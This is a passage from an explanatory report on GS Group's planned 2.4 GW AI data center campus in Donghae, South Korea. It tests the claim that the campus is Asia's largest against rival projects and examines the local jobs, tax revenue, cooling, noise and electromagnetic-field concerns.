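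The evidence of foreign demand is stronger, though much of it is about other countries. Anthropic's contracts alone are equivalent to more than 70% of the 8.4 GW South Korea wants by 2029. But Macquarie and GIC are looking first at sites in the United States, and Nscale's center is there too. In South Korea, the clearest commitment by a foreign user is Amazon's in Ulsan. Amazon also runs a data center in Seoul and has begun building another elsewhere in the country.

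Other large announcements include less detail about who will use the computers. In July Nvidia described plans with Naver and the investment company Brookfield to expand the Sejong center to about 100,000 GPUs, more than three times the size announced in June. It also announced a partnership with SK worth more than $500 billion, intended to serve global demand. Nvidia sells GPUs and Brookfield invests, so both still need someone to pay for the computing. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI appeared with President Lee at a summit in San Francisco the same week and praised South Korea's role in AI, but neither announced a lease there, according to Nvidia's account.

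South Korea has some advantages for foreign tenants. It makes much of the memory that AI chips need, and its builders are used to large industrial projects. A model can be trained far from its users, so Donghae's distance from Seoul matters less than it would for an ordinary data center. The idle power station nearby is another attraction, though the power supply is still unsettled and much of the electricity will probably come from coal.

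How much the country earns will depend on what GS sells. If foreign companies bring their own GPUs, South Korea will mainly earn money from rent and electricity. Based on the figures above, that would come to about 2.9 billion won per megawatt a year, or 3.5 trillion won for all of phase one. At the price Anthropic is paying Nscale, the computing would be worth about 27 trillion won. Much of the difference pays for the GPUs, so most of it would go to Nvidia whichever company bought them, though Korean memory manufacturers would get a share.

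## Is it Asia's biggest AI data center campus?

The Donghae campus is Asia's biggest only under narrow definitions. GS plans 2.4 GW there, more than either of the Indian projects The Korea Herald compared it with, but less than half of the 5 GW the United Arab Emirates plans in Abu Dhabi. Developers have also floated 3 GW at two other Asian sites, one of them in South Korea. Nothing in Donghae is running yet, and the only block with a building permit is slightly smaller than the data center SK is building in Ulsan.

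### Where the claim comes from

The president's office said the project would "become Asia's largest AI infrastructure facility", according to The Korea Times. President Lee used almost the same wording in his speech. Neither specified how size was measured or listed rival facilities. 배 also calls the data center Asia's largest without any qualification. Governor Woo, quoted by 배, makes the narrower claim that this is South Korea's first start on a gigawatt-scale AI data center.

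GS qualifies its claim. In 장's report, the 2.4 GW is Asia's largest *danil gijun*, literally "on a single basis". This probably means a single site, but it could also mean one company's project, which might be spread over several sites.

The Korea Times article came from the news agency Yonhap, which described the campus more cautiously than the officials it quoted. Yonhap wrote that the finished campus is expected to become "one of Asia's largest".

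Of these reporters, only No, in The Korea Herald, gives a basis for the claim. No writes that the campus is "poised to be the largest single complex of its kind in Asia", ahead of Google's 1 GW campus and two campuses totaling 1.8 GW from AirTrunk, an Australian data center company backed by the investment firm Blackstone. The word "poised" matters because all these statements are about a campus that GS has only begun to build. The Herald's headline omits it and says that GS has laid the first stone of Asia's biggest campus.

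### The two Indian rivals

Both of No's rivals are in Andhra Pradesh, a state on India's southeast coast, and the figures match Indian press reports. Business Today's *Blackstone backed AirTrunk plans ₹1.03 lakh crore investment in Andhra Pradesh* (2026) puts AirTrunk's two campuses at up to 1.8 GW combined. As of 14 November, two weeks before the ceremony in Donghae, the company had just submitted a detailed project report to the state government, so AirTrunk is at an earlier stage than GS.

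Google is further along. It announced its hub in the port city of Visakhapatnam in October 2025 and began construction in April 2026, according to Deshmukh (2026), in *Google、ヴィシャーカーパトナムに1GWのAIハブ*, a blog post summarizing an interview in the Indian newspaper Business Standard. In August, AsiaOne's *Google's $19b India data centre project battles water, wildlife concerns* (2026) described a hillside above the site stripped to red earth and cut into terraces. (The $19 billion is in Singapore dollars. In US dollars it is 15 billion.)

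What No calls Google's campus is really three. Dhruvaraj (2026), in *Google’s $15 billion Vizag AI hub to support local AI services*, reports that Google will spread the hub over three locations with several buildings each. The capacity is also less certain than it looks. The New Indian Express' *AdaniConneX's Vizag data centres to use air cooling, cut freshwater consumption* (2026) gives about 1 GW for the campuses that Google's Indian partner, AdaniConneX, is developing. But a local campaign against the data centers lists 1 GW at Tarluvada, 1 GW at Rambilli and 512 MW at Adavivaram:

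1,000 MW + 1,000 MW + 512 MW ≈ 2.5 GW

That would put Google slightly ahead of GS. The list comes from Stop Dirty Data Centers' *Oppose Setting up of 6.5 GW AI Data Centers in Visakhapatnam*, and campaigners have an obvious reason to prefer the larger figure. But they give the area of each site to a fraction of an acre, which suggests that they used official land records. The figures may differ because Google has committed to 1 GW, while the three sites could eventually hold 2.5 GW. If so, 2.5 GW is the fairer comparison with GS's 2.4 GW, much of which has no announced site.

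No's comparison is therefore correct on the usual figures, but it proves only that Donghae is bigger than two projects. They may have been the easiest comparisons to think of, since both had been in the Indian news in the weeks before the groundbreaking.

### Does Asia include the Gulf?

The largest plan that No leaves out is the UAE-US AI Campus in Abu Dhabi, unveiled in May 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) gave its size as 5 GW and called it the largest such deployment outside the United States. If that is right, Donghae can be Asia's biggest only if the Gulf doesn't count as Asia.

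The UAE counts as Asia geographically, and the United Nations' statisticians list it under Western Asia. In business, though, "Asia" often means the countries from India to Japan, and many international companies manage their Gulf business through a division that also covers Europe and Africa. GS may well have meant Asia in that narrower sense, but nobody at the ceremony is reported to have said so.

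The Abu Dhabi campus may be split across several sites. Iran attacked the UAE with missiles and drones this year in retaliation for American and Israeli airstrikes, and damaged two of Amazon's data centers there in March. Six people familiar with the project told Reuters that the government was revising its plans, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). The original design was a single 26-square-kilometer campus. Four of the six said it would now probably become a network of data centers across the country, some perhaps underground. The first phase, a 1 GW cluster called Stargate UAE, is expected to go ahead on its present site with more protection against attack.

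G42, the Emirati AI company leading the project, said that work was going as planned and that the details were under continuous review. That statement doesn't really contradict the sources. If the sources are right, the largest single site in the UAE could end up at about 1 GW, which would make GS's claim to the largest single campus much stronger.

Saudi Arabia has a larger planned total but no single campus as large. The Saudi business newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah reported in September that the state-backed company Humain was going ahead with plans for more than 6 GW across the kingdom.

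### Other candidates in Asia

Even without the Gulf, Donghae has rivals that No doesn't mention. The most serious is the data center that the conglomerate Reliance Industries is building at Jamnagar, on India's west coast. Press reports in January 2025 put its planned capacity at 3 GW, but the firm commitments are much smaller. In February 2026 Reliance's chairman, Mukesh Ambani, said that construction had begun and that more than 120 MW would open in the second half of the year. In June Reliance agreed to build 168 MW for Meta within two years. The Pioneer's *RIL, Meta partner to develop 168 MW AI enabled data centre* (2026) reports that the deal includes an option to expand.

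Donghae is not the largest announced project even within South Korea. In February 2025 an investor group called Stock Farm Road announced a 3 GW data center in South Jeolla Province, in the southwest, that would cost up to $35 billion. The group hoped to finish it in 2028. The project is not part of the government's national plan, and if Governor Woo is right that Donghae is the country's first gigawatt-scale project to start construction, it has not broken ground.

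SK rivals GS Group more in total planned capacity than at any single site. It plans 15 GW nationwide, but only 1 GW of the capacity due by 2029 is for Ulsan.

Johor, the Malaysian state across the water from Singapore, has one of the largest concentrations of data centers in Southeast Asia. Industry estimates in mid-2025 put its total capacity, including planned sites and those under construction, at about 5.8 GW, of which around 0.5 GW was operating. That total is divided among many companies. One of the larger single sites, a park owned by the Malaysian group YTL, had a planned capacity of 500 MW.

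China is the hardest case. Its government has steered data centers toward regions with cheap land, cool weather and plenty of wind, sun or coal. The main clusters include Zhangbei, northwest of Beijing, Ulanqab and Horinger in Inner Mongolia, and Zhongwei in the northwestern region of Ningxia. Chinese officials usually count racks (the cabinets that hold servers) instead of gigawatts. A standard rack in these statistics represents 2.5 kilowatts, which allows a rough conversion:

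2.4 GW ÷ 2.5 kW per rack = 960,000 standard racks

China's industry ministry counted 10.85 million standard racks in use in June 2025, equivalent to about 27 GW. A cluster with 9% of those racks would match the full capacity GS plans. Zhangjiakou, the city that includes Zhangbei, reported about 1.5 million servers by early 2024, which would draw 600 to 750 MW at 400 to 500 watts each.

Individual Chinese campuses have been much smaller. China Telecom's park near Horinger, which often appears on lists of the world's largest data centers, was designed for about 100,000 racks, or 250 MW at the standard 2.5 kW per rack. Newer AI buildings use far more power per rack, so this rate may understate their capacity. Many of the older servers run shopping sites, videos and company software, and it isn't clear how much of such a campus should count as an AI data center.

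| Project | Planned | Under construction | Operating | First opening | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GS, Donghae | 2.4 GW | 1.2 GW phase, of which 0.1 GW has a building permit | None | Second quarter of 2028 | 장, November 2026 |
| UAE-US AI Campus, Abu Dhabi | 5 GW, probably at several sites | 1 GW phase | None confirmed | First 0.2 GW due in 2026 | The Straits Times, September 2026 |
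| Google, Visakhapatnam | 1 GW at three sites | Hub started April 2026 | None | 2028 | Dhruvaraj, October 2026; Deshmukh, August 2026 |
| AirTrunk, Andhra Pradesh | Up to 1.8 GW at two sites | None reported | None | – | Business Today, November 2026 |
| Reliance, Jamnagar | 3 GW, unconfirmed | At least 0.12 GW | None confirmed | Second half of 2026 | Press reports, January 2025; Ambani, February 2026 |
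| South Jeolla proposal | 3 GW | None reported | None | 2028 in the original plan | Developer's announcement, February 2025 |
| SK, Ulsan | 1 GW | 0.1 GW | None | 2027 | Han, June 2026; The Korea Times, November 2026 |
| Johor, whole state | About 5.8 GW in total | About 0.3 GW | About 0.5 GW | Already open | Industry estimates, mid-2025 |
| Zhangjiakou, including Zhangbei | – | – | Roughly 0.7 GW | Already open | Estimate from server count, early 2024 |
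| Ulanqab, Horinger, Zhongwei | – | – | Open, mostly counted in racks | Already open | – |

(Dashes mark missing figures. The older entries, especially those for Johor and China, are probably too low by now.)

By planned capacity, GS's claim is false if Asia includes the Gulf and Abu Dhabi's planned 5 GW is all on one site. If the Gulf is excluded, the claim depends on how credible the two 3 GW proposals are. Reliance has not publicly committed to 3 GW in its deal with Meta, and the Jeolla project shows little sign of progress. Among projects whose developers have announced the capacity and started work, Donghae is probably the largest, though a large new campus in China could still surpass it.

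### One campus or several?

GS's claim depends on the word "single", because some regions plan far more data center capacity than Donghae. Andhra Pradesh alone is preparing its grid for more than 15 GW of data centers by 2034, according to Ilyas (2026), in *AP Unveils Power Roadmap to Support 15GW Data Centre Demand*. That is over six times the Donghae plan. The two projects in No's comparison add up to 2.8 GW, which is also more than Donghae's planned capacity.

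But Donghae may not be a single campus either. GS has a site for only 700 MW and has not announced where the rest will go. The whole project could reasonably be called one campus if the later sites adjoin the present one, but if they are several kilometers away, it will be more like Google's hub in Visakhapatnam.

AirTrunk would then have a better claim, because two campuses that total 1.8 GW must include at least one of 900 MW or more. Reliance would also have a better claim if the campaigners' list is accurate, because it shows a 1.5 GW project at Bhogapuram, near Visakhapatnam, that is separate from Jamnagar.

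Donghae is also small in area and is not Asia's physically largest site. The plot in Bukpyeong covers about a quarter of a square kilometer, and at the same density, all 2.4 GW would take about 0.9 square kilometers. Google's three sites cover about 2.5 square kilometers by the campaigners' figures, and Reliance's at Bhogapuram covers about 3.5. The original Abu Dhabi design covers 26, about a hundred times the plot in Bukpyeong. These differences reflect the price and shape of the land more than computing capacity, since flat desert is easier to find than flat ground on South Korea's mountainous east coast.

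GS's campus compares better by announced cost. The Korea Times converts its 120 trillion won total to about $90 billion, compared with $15 billion for Google's hub, about $11 billion for AirTrunk's two campuses and $30 billion for the first phase in Abu Dhabi. The comparison overstates GS's lead, because its total includes chips that tenants will probably buy. AirTrunk's total is only about $6 million per megawatt, far too little to include chips. GS's construction budget alone is about $22 billion, which is still more than either Indian project, but it covers more capacity.

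### Whose gigawatts?

A ranking is also meaningful only if all these companies measure capacity the same way. GS has not said whether its 2.4 GW is total power or the IT load, and most of its rivals' figures are no clearer.

If GS counts total power and AirTrunk counts only the IT load, GS's lead of 600 MW would disappear. At a PUE of 1.35, Donghae would have 1.78 GW for its computers, slightly less than AirTrunk's 1.8 GW. But if GS's 2.4 GW is the IT load and the 3 GW reported for Jamnagar is total power, Jamnagar would have about 2.3 GW for its computers at a PUE of 1.3, slightly less than Donghae.

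At a PUE of 1.3, any rival with a published figure between about 1.85 and 3.1 GW could be larger or smaller than Donghae. That range includes Jamnagar, the Jeolla proposal and the higher estimate for Google, but not Google's official 1 GW or Abu Dhabi's 5 GW. Abu Dhabi would need a PUE above 2 to have only 2.4 GW of computing, which would be very inefficient for a new data center, even in the desert.

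### What is actually being built

GS's claim looks strongest when comparing the phases that developers say they have started. Phase one in Donghae is 1.2 GW, larger than the 1 GW phase in Abu Dhabi and Google's 1 GW hub, so the claim is defensible even if the Gulf counts as part of Asia. But developers decide how large a phase is. GS could have defined phase one as the first 700 MW or the whole 2.4 GW without changing the construction it started.

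The building permit is harder to inflate, and it covers 100 MW. On that measure Donghae is well down the list:

| Project | Capacity of the first part |
|---|---|
| Abu Dhabi, first stage | 200 MW |
| Jamnagar, for Meta | 168 MW |
| SK, Ulsan | 103 MW |
| GS, Donghae, first block | 100 MW |

The part of the Donghae campus that GS may legally build today would not be the largest data center under construction in South Korea, let alone in Asia. It would be unfair to apply this test only to GS, since Google has presumably not started every building of its 1 GW hub and AirTrunk has only a proposal.

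Donghae is not Asia's biggest AI data center campus by operating capacity, because it has none running, while Johor and the Chinese clusters have hundreds of megawatts. Abu Dhabi should join them soon. In June, TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026) reported that the first phase would begin operating before the end of the year. In late October, EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026) still gave 2026 as the date for the first 200 MW.

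The first buildings in Donghae and Visakhapatnam could open within months of each other. GS's first block is due by the end of June 2028. *Google Data Centre To Be Inaugurated On August 15, 2028* (Aruna, 2026) reports that Andhra Pradesh's chief minister, Chandrababu Naidu, has promised to inaugurate Google's data center on that date, India's Independence Day. That looks optimistic, because Google's Alexander Smith said in August 2026 that the first phase would take another 24 to 30 months, or until between August 2028 and February 2029.

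GS's best chance of having the biggest campus in operation comes after that. If it avoids another delay and finishes phase one in 2029, it will have 1.2 GW running in Donghae. Google expects to finish its full hub in about 2031, and Stargate UAE will have 1 GW when complete. Donghae could then be the largest single AI campus in Asia for a while, even with the Gulf included, if the additional land is close by, Abu Dhabi has not added a second phase, and no Chinese company has built something larger.

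## What will Donghae gain, and what worries residents?

GS estimates that phase one will need a cumulative total of about 70,000 workers during construction and about 1,000 once it is running, including indirect jobs such as those at contractors. 장 reported both figures from the groundbreaking. The jobs would be a real gain for a city of fewer than 90,000 people, but GS has not announced how many will go to residents. Residents also worry about noise, heat and electromagnetic fields, and about whether anyone will assess the campus as a whole.

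At a press conference in July, three weeks after the city signed its agreement with GS, Donghae's mayor said that a company's arrival would count as a success only if it brought more good jobs for citizens. 함 reports that he also warned against a huge building with no connection to the local economy. At that point the city still had to find out how many people the campus would employ, who its customers would be and how it would operate.

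### Construction jobs

A cumulative total can be larger than the number of people at work at any one time. If 1,000 people work on a site for three months and another 1,000 replace them, the cumulative total is 2,000, even though the site never had more than 1,000 workers at once. GS's estimate could be a count of individuals, months of work or days of work.

Korean builders often count in worker-days, but that can hardly be the unit here. At about 270,000 won a day, a typical construction wage, the whole workforce would cost very little:

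70,000 worker-days × 270,000 won ≈ 19 billion won

That is about 0.1% of the 15 trillion won budget. Worker-months are more plausible. Construction of phase one should last about 37 months, from the groundbreaking to the end of 2029:

70,000 worker-months ÷ 37 months ≈ 1,900 people on site, on average

If the 70,000 are individuals, the average depends on how long each one stays. Most of these jobs will end with phase one, though some workers could move on to phase two. Many workers will probably come from elsewhere, since a city of this size is unlikely to have enough electricians and pipefitters. 배 reports that the province and GS plan to encourage workers to use Donghae's shops and lodgings.

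### Jobs that last

Estimates of the permanent workforce vary. 배 gives a range of several hundred to just over 1,000, including indirect jobs. According to 함, Governor Woo said in August that 300 to 2,000 people would be based at the site.

GS's own estimate works out to 67 jobs for each trillion won spent on construction:

1,000 jobs ÷ 15 trillion won ≈ 67 jobs per trillion won

If phase one also uses half of the planned equipment budget, its total cost is 60 trillion won and the ratio falls to 17. The choice of total matters a great deal when comparing GS with other projects:

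| Project | Operating jobs | Investment counted | Jobs per trillion won |
|---|---|---|---|
| GS, phase one | About 1,000, direct and indirect | Construction, 15 trillion won | 67 |
| GS, phase one | About 1,000, direct and indirect | Construction and equipment, 60 trillion won | 17 |
| Two planned data centers in Busan | About 300, direct | 1.8 trillion won | 167 |
| Data centers in Virginia, 2020–2025 | Permanent jobs | About 70 billion won per job | 14 |

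The Busan figures come from the City of Busan's *Busan Signs MOU with IGIS Asset Management Co., Ltd* (2025) and describe a plan. At Busan's rate, phase one would create about 2,500 direct jobs, so GS's estimate is modest by comparison. 손 reports the Virginia ratio from Food & Water Watch, an American campaign group. It is close to GS's ratio when equipment is included.

Existing data centers each employ few people. 손 cites a survey of 17 data centers in Chile by the technology magazine Rest of World, which found at most 1,547 regular workers in total, or about 90 per center. Some centers had only about 20. Many of the jobs were in security and cleaning. Most of these sites are probably far smaller than the Donghae campus, but employment doesn't grow in proportion to power, because one technician can look after many identical racks.

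According to 손, a report by Virginia's legislature attributed 74,000 jobs to data centers in 2021–2023, including 59,000 in construction. Of the 15,000 jobs in operation, about 4,400, or 29%, were at the data centers themselves. At the same ratio, about 290 of GS's 1,000 jobs would be direct, which is close to the bottom of the governor's range.

손 also cites the Brookings Institution, an American research organization, which found that simple estimates exaggerate the effect on local jobs by up to three times because they ignore growth that would have happened anyway. This objection may be weaker in Donghae, where the mayor says the population is falling and young people are moving away.

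Woo told skeptics that filling empty industrial land is already a gain, which is fair if no other employer wanted the plot. The governor also expects related companies to follow, but many of them could work from Seoul. Even if 1,000 workers each earned 40 million won a year, their combined pay would be only 40 billion won, about 2% of what phase one would spend on electricity at full load.

### What has GS promised?

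The province has described local benefits in hiring, training and spending. 배 reports that local people will get at least "a certain proportion" of some construction jobs, namely those for guards, cleaners, signallers, general service staff and skilled tradespeople. After completion, residents and local specialists are to have priority for jobs in operations and building management.

The report of these terms gives no percentage, no definition of "local" and no penalty for missing the target. Apart from the skilled trades, most jobs under the quota are not the "good jobs" the mayor asked for. University courses may help more. GS's engineers are to help design courses, teach and mentor students at Kangwon National, Hallym and Catholic Kwandong universities, with a path to employment. None of the three has its main campus in Donghae, so the province could meet its aim of keeping young people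 in Gangwon even if few of them come from Donghae.

GS and the city have set up a joint council to discuss local hiring and the economy. 장 reports that they will also monitor how construction and operation affect the environment and daily life. The council can settle practical problems, but no report so far says it has the power to order GS to do anything. The Asia Business Daily's *Surging Demand for AIDC* reports that discord emerged when a similar public-private council first met about an 80 MW data center in Incheon, west of Seoul, and that opponents arranged to meet the district mayor.

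Donghae was still working out what to ask GS for shortly before construction began. Newspim reported that the city held an interim briefing on possible cooperation projects on 19 November, nine days before the groundbreaking ceremony. The city's strongest bargaining tool is probably its control over building permits, which GS still needs for most of phase one. It could ask GS to commit to a hiring percentage in writing before the company applies for the next block.

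### Tax income

Neither GS nor the city appears to have published a forecast of the campus's tax revenue. In The Korea Times' *Why not Gangnam?* (2026), a council member in Seoul's Geumcheon District claims that a data center there would bring the district no tax revenue. Donghae should receive more, partly because cities in a province collect the local tax on company profits, which in Seoul goes to the metropolitan government.

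The largest part of the budget will bring in little, however. South Korea's property tax covers land and buildings but not servers, so the city cannot tax the GPUs every year. The usual rate on a commercial or industrial building is 0.25% of 70% of its official value. As an upper limit, suppose the whole construction budget counted:

15 trillion won × 70% × 0.25% ≈ 26 billion won a year

The real amount would be much lower, because official values are usually well below construction costs and the budget includes interest and equipment. New buildings in industrial complexes have also often received a property tax discount for their first five years. The tax on profits could eventually be worth more, but a company with 12 trillion won of debt may not report much profit at first.

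The coal plant could bring Donghae a smaller gain in tax revenue. Thermal power stations pay a local tax of 0.6 won per kilowatt-hour, which the province shares with the host city. If the campus used all of the Bukpyeong plant's idle capacity, revenue from the tax would rise by about 4.4 billion won a year, but people living near the plant would be exposed to more of its exhaust.

### The debate in November

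Public discussion of the campus's effects picked up in the month before the groundbreaking. On 6 November, Democratic Party members of the city council invited experts to speak at a local library. According to 이, the lecture covered economic benefits, heat from air cooling and low-frequency noise. President Lee and Governor Woo are also Democrats, so the questions did not come only from political opponents.

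The city briefed its council on 19 November, emphasizing residents' safety, as 이 also reported. GS representatives then met residents on 20 November in the auditorium of the city's lifelong learning center. 이 reports that they presented the construction stages, measures against noise and electromagnetic fields, and plans to use local resources. Residents wanted firmer commitments on local jobs and environmental checks that reflect the size of the whole project.

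By then the city had already granted the first building permit, and the ceremony was eight days away. Residents could still influence the cable route and later blocks, but they had little chance of changing the decision to build. Even so, GS has consulted more than most developers. The Korea Times reports that developers had held a briefing or hearing for only 26 of 112 data centers completed or under construction.

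Woo had dismissed some of the broader worries in August, arguing that tourism was safe because the site stands apart, and that electricity problems like those in the United States would not burden Koreans because KEPCO controls the supply. KEPCO's national rates do protect Donghae from a sudden local increase. But if the utility builds new lines for the campus and GS doesn't cover the cost, customers across the country will pay for them.

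### Heat and water

A data center removes heat in two steps. Air or liquid first carries it away from the chips, and other equipment then releases it outside. Liquid cooling at the chip therefore doesn't make the heat disappear, and it doesn't necessarily use much water, since the same liquid can circulate for years. The effects on neighbors depend mainly on the second step:

| Where the heat goes | Fresh water | Noise | Main local effect |
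|---|---|---|---|
| Outdoor air | Very little | Highest, from rows of large fans | Warmer air near the buildings |
| Evaporating water | Up to about 3,500 tonnes a day per 100 MW | Usually lower | Demand on the water supply |
| The sea | Very little | Lowest, mainly from pumps | Warmer water near the outlet |

The councillors' lecture concerned the first option. If the 700 MW planned for the Bukpyeong plot is total power, the heat is considerable for such a small area:

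700 million watts ÷ 264,000 square meters ≈ 2,650 watts per square meter

Strong midday sunshine delivers about 1,000 watts per square meter, but the data center would also release heat at night. Most of the warm air would rise and mix with the sea breeze, so the effect on homes depends on the wind, the height of the outlets and how far away the homes are.

손 cites a study of more than 6,000 large data centers by researchers at Cambridge, Nanyang Technological University in Singapore and elsewhere. Using satellite data from 2004 to 2024, they found that temperatures around the centers rose by an average of 2°C, and by 9.1°C in the most extreme case. Satellites measure the temperature of the ground and roofs, not the air temperature that people feel. Replacing grass with concrete also warms a surface, even when no servers are running, so the study probably overstates how much the computers'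 heat warms the air.

Evaporative cooling would reduce the need for fans, but if phase one shed all its heat this way at full load, it could use about 42,000 tonnes of water a day. Donghae's residents together use less than 27,000 tonnes a day, assuming 300 liters per person. This is a good reason for GS to prefer dry cooling, and may explain why President Lee was interested in LG's water-free system at the ceremony.

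Using seawater would avoid much of this conflict, but 배 says only that GS may study it in future. For comparison, developers in Chuncheon, elsewhere in Gangwon, plan to cool data centers with 241,000 tonnes a day of cold water from the Soyanggang Dam and expect to use 64% less energy than with outdoor air, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Transforming Data Centers*. The water would warm from an average of 9.5°C to about 14.5°C.

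That flow can carry away only about 58 MW of heat if the water warms by 5°C, but the site is supposed to host 240 MW of data centers. Either the water will warm by more than 5°C or the centers will need additional cooling. With the same 5°C rise, the first block in Donghae would need about 430,000 tonnes of seawater a day and phase one about 5.2 million, more than the dam's average discharge of 3.4 million. The sea off Donghae is also much warmer in summer than the dam's deep water. Seawater could still cool modern GPU servers, which can use fairly warm liquid for cooling, but GS would have to protect pipes from salt and sea life and avoid harming fisheries at the outlet.

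### Noise

Most of the steady noise from a data center comes from fans, pumps and chillers. Diesel generators are louder but normally run only during tests and power cuts. 손 reports that the noise can carry for hundreds of meters. Levels above 85 decibels can damage hearing, and some studies have linked 65 decibels to stress and higher blood pressure.

손 also quotes an American campaigner who puts the noise of very large data centers at 97 decibels. The figure comes without a distance, so it is hard to tell what neighbors would hear. In open air, the level from a small source falls by about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles. If the 97 decibels applied 10 meters from a generator, the level would be about 77 at 100 meters and 57 at a kilometer.

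Low-frequency noise is harder to block than high-pitched sound. A 100-hertz hum has a wavelength of 3.4 meters, so it bends around barriers and passes through walls more easily. Standard sound meters also give low frequencies less weight because people hear them less well, so a hum can keep someone awake even when the reading looks acceptable. GS could reduce the hum by using larger, slower fans and placing equipment on the side away from homes.

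Seven identical blocks at the same distance would be about 8.5 decibels louder than one, and people perceive a 10-decibel increase as roughly twice as loud. A test of the first 100 MW could therefore lead residents to underestimate the noise from the finished plot.

### Electromagnetic fields and the market

Every cable that carries alternating current produces a magnetic field. The field grows with the current and weakens quickly with distance. Soil doesn't block it, but an underground line's conductors lie close together, so their fields largely cancel out a short way from the cable.

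In September 2025, the science ministry and the Korea Communications Agency measured electromagnetic waves at six data centers. The Korea Times reports that all six were at about 1% of the human safety standard. For power lines, the Korean limit is 83.3 microtesla, so 1% would be about 0.8. The limit protects against immediate effects on nerves and muscles. Evidence of long-term harm is weak, though the World Health Organization's cancer agency classes these fields as "possibly carcinogenic" because some studies found more childhood leukemia in homes averaging above 0.3 to 0.4 microtesla. Levels in nearby homes should normally be lower than at the data center.

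These measurements are reassuring, but the Donghae campus will need far more power than most existing centers. At 154 kilovolts, the voltage SK uses in Ulsan, 100 MW requires about 375 amperes and 700 MW about 2,600. Government and industry have argued that most centers around Seoul are too small to need new high-voltage lines, but the Donghae campus is large enough to need them.

GS changed the route of the underground line that runs from the Bukpyeong substation after hearing from residents. 장 reports that it will now go around the Bukpyeong five-day market area, where a traditional market is held every fifth day. The detour spares traders the digging and keeps the cable away from the crowds. It may also take the line past other homes or shops, so GS should publish the new route and the expected field strengths.

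People elsewhere in the country also worry about fire, especially in lithium-ion backup batteries. A damaged cell can overheat and ignite the cells next to it, and water may not stop the reaction quickly. In September 2025, a battery fire at a government data center in Daejeon knocked out hundreds of public services. Donghae's industrial site should at least give fire engines better access than the six-meter alley that worries residents in Geumcheon.

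### Who checks the whole campus?

South Korea's Environmental Impact Assessment Act does not list data centers among the projects that need a full assessment, but it does list industrial complexes of at least 150,000 square meters. GS's plot alone is larger than that, so the assessment should have taken place when developers prepared the Bukpyeong complex, before anyone planned to put 700 MW of computers there. 배's list of the project's main approvals contains no separate environmental review.

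Building the Bukpyeong plot in blocks probably makes little difference to this requirement, which depends on land area rather than megawatts. The other 500 MW of phase one may need roughly 190,000 square meters of additional land, enough to require a full assessment if GS develops it as a new industrial complex. Ready-made plots in an existing complex might need no new assessment. Splitting the land into small pieces would not automatically avoid a review, because the law has rules for adding neighboring developments together.

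Residents are asking for more than the law seems to guarantee. GS could meet their demand voluntarily by modeling noise, heat and water use for all 700 MW, and later for the additional land. Measuring noise and temperature around the site before the first block opens in 2028 would also help, because the joint council will otherwise have no baseline when residents complain.
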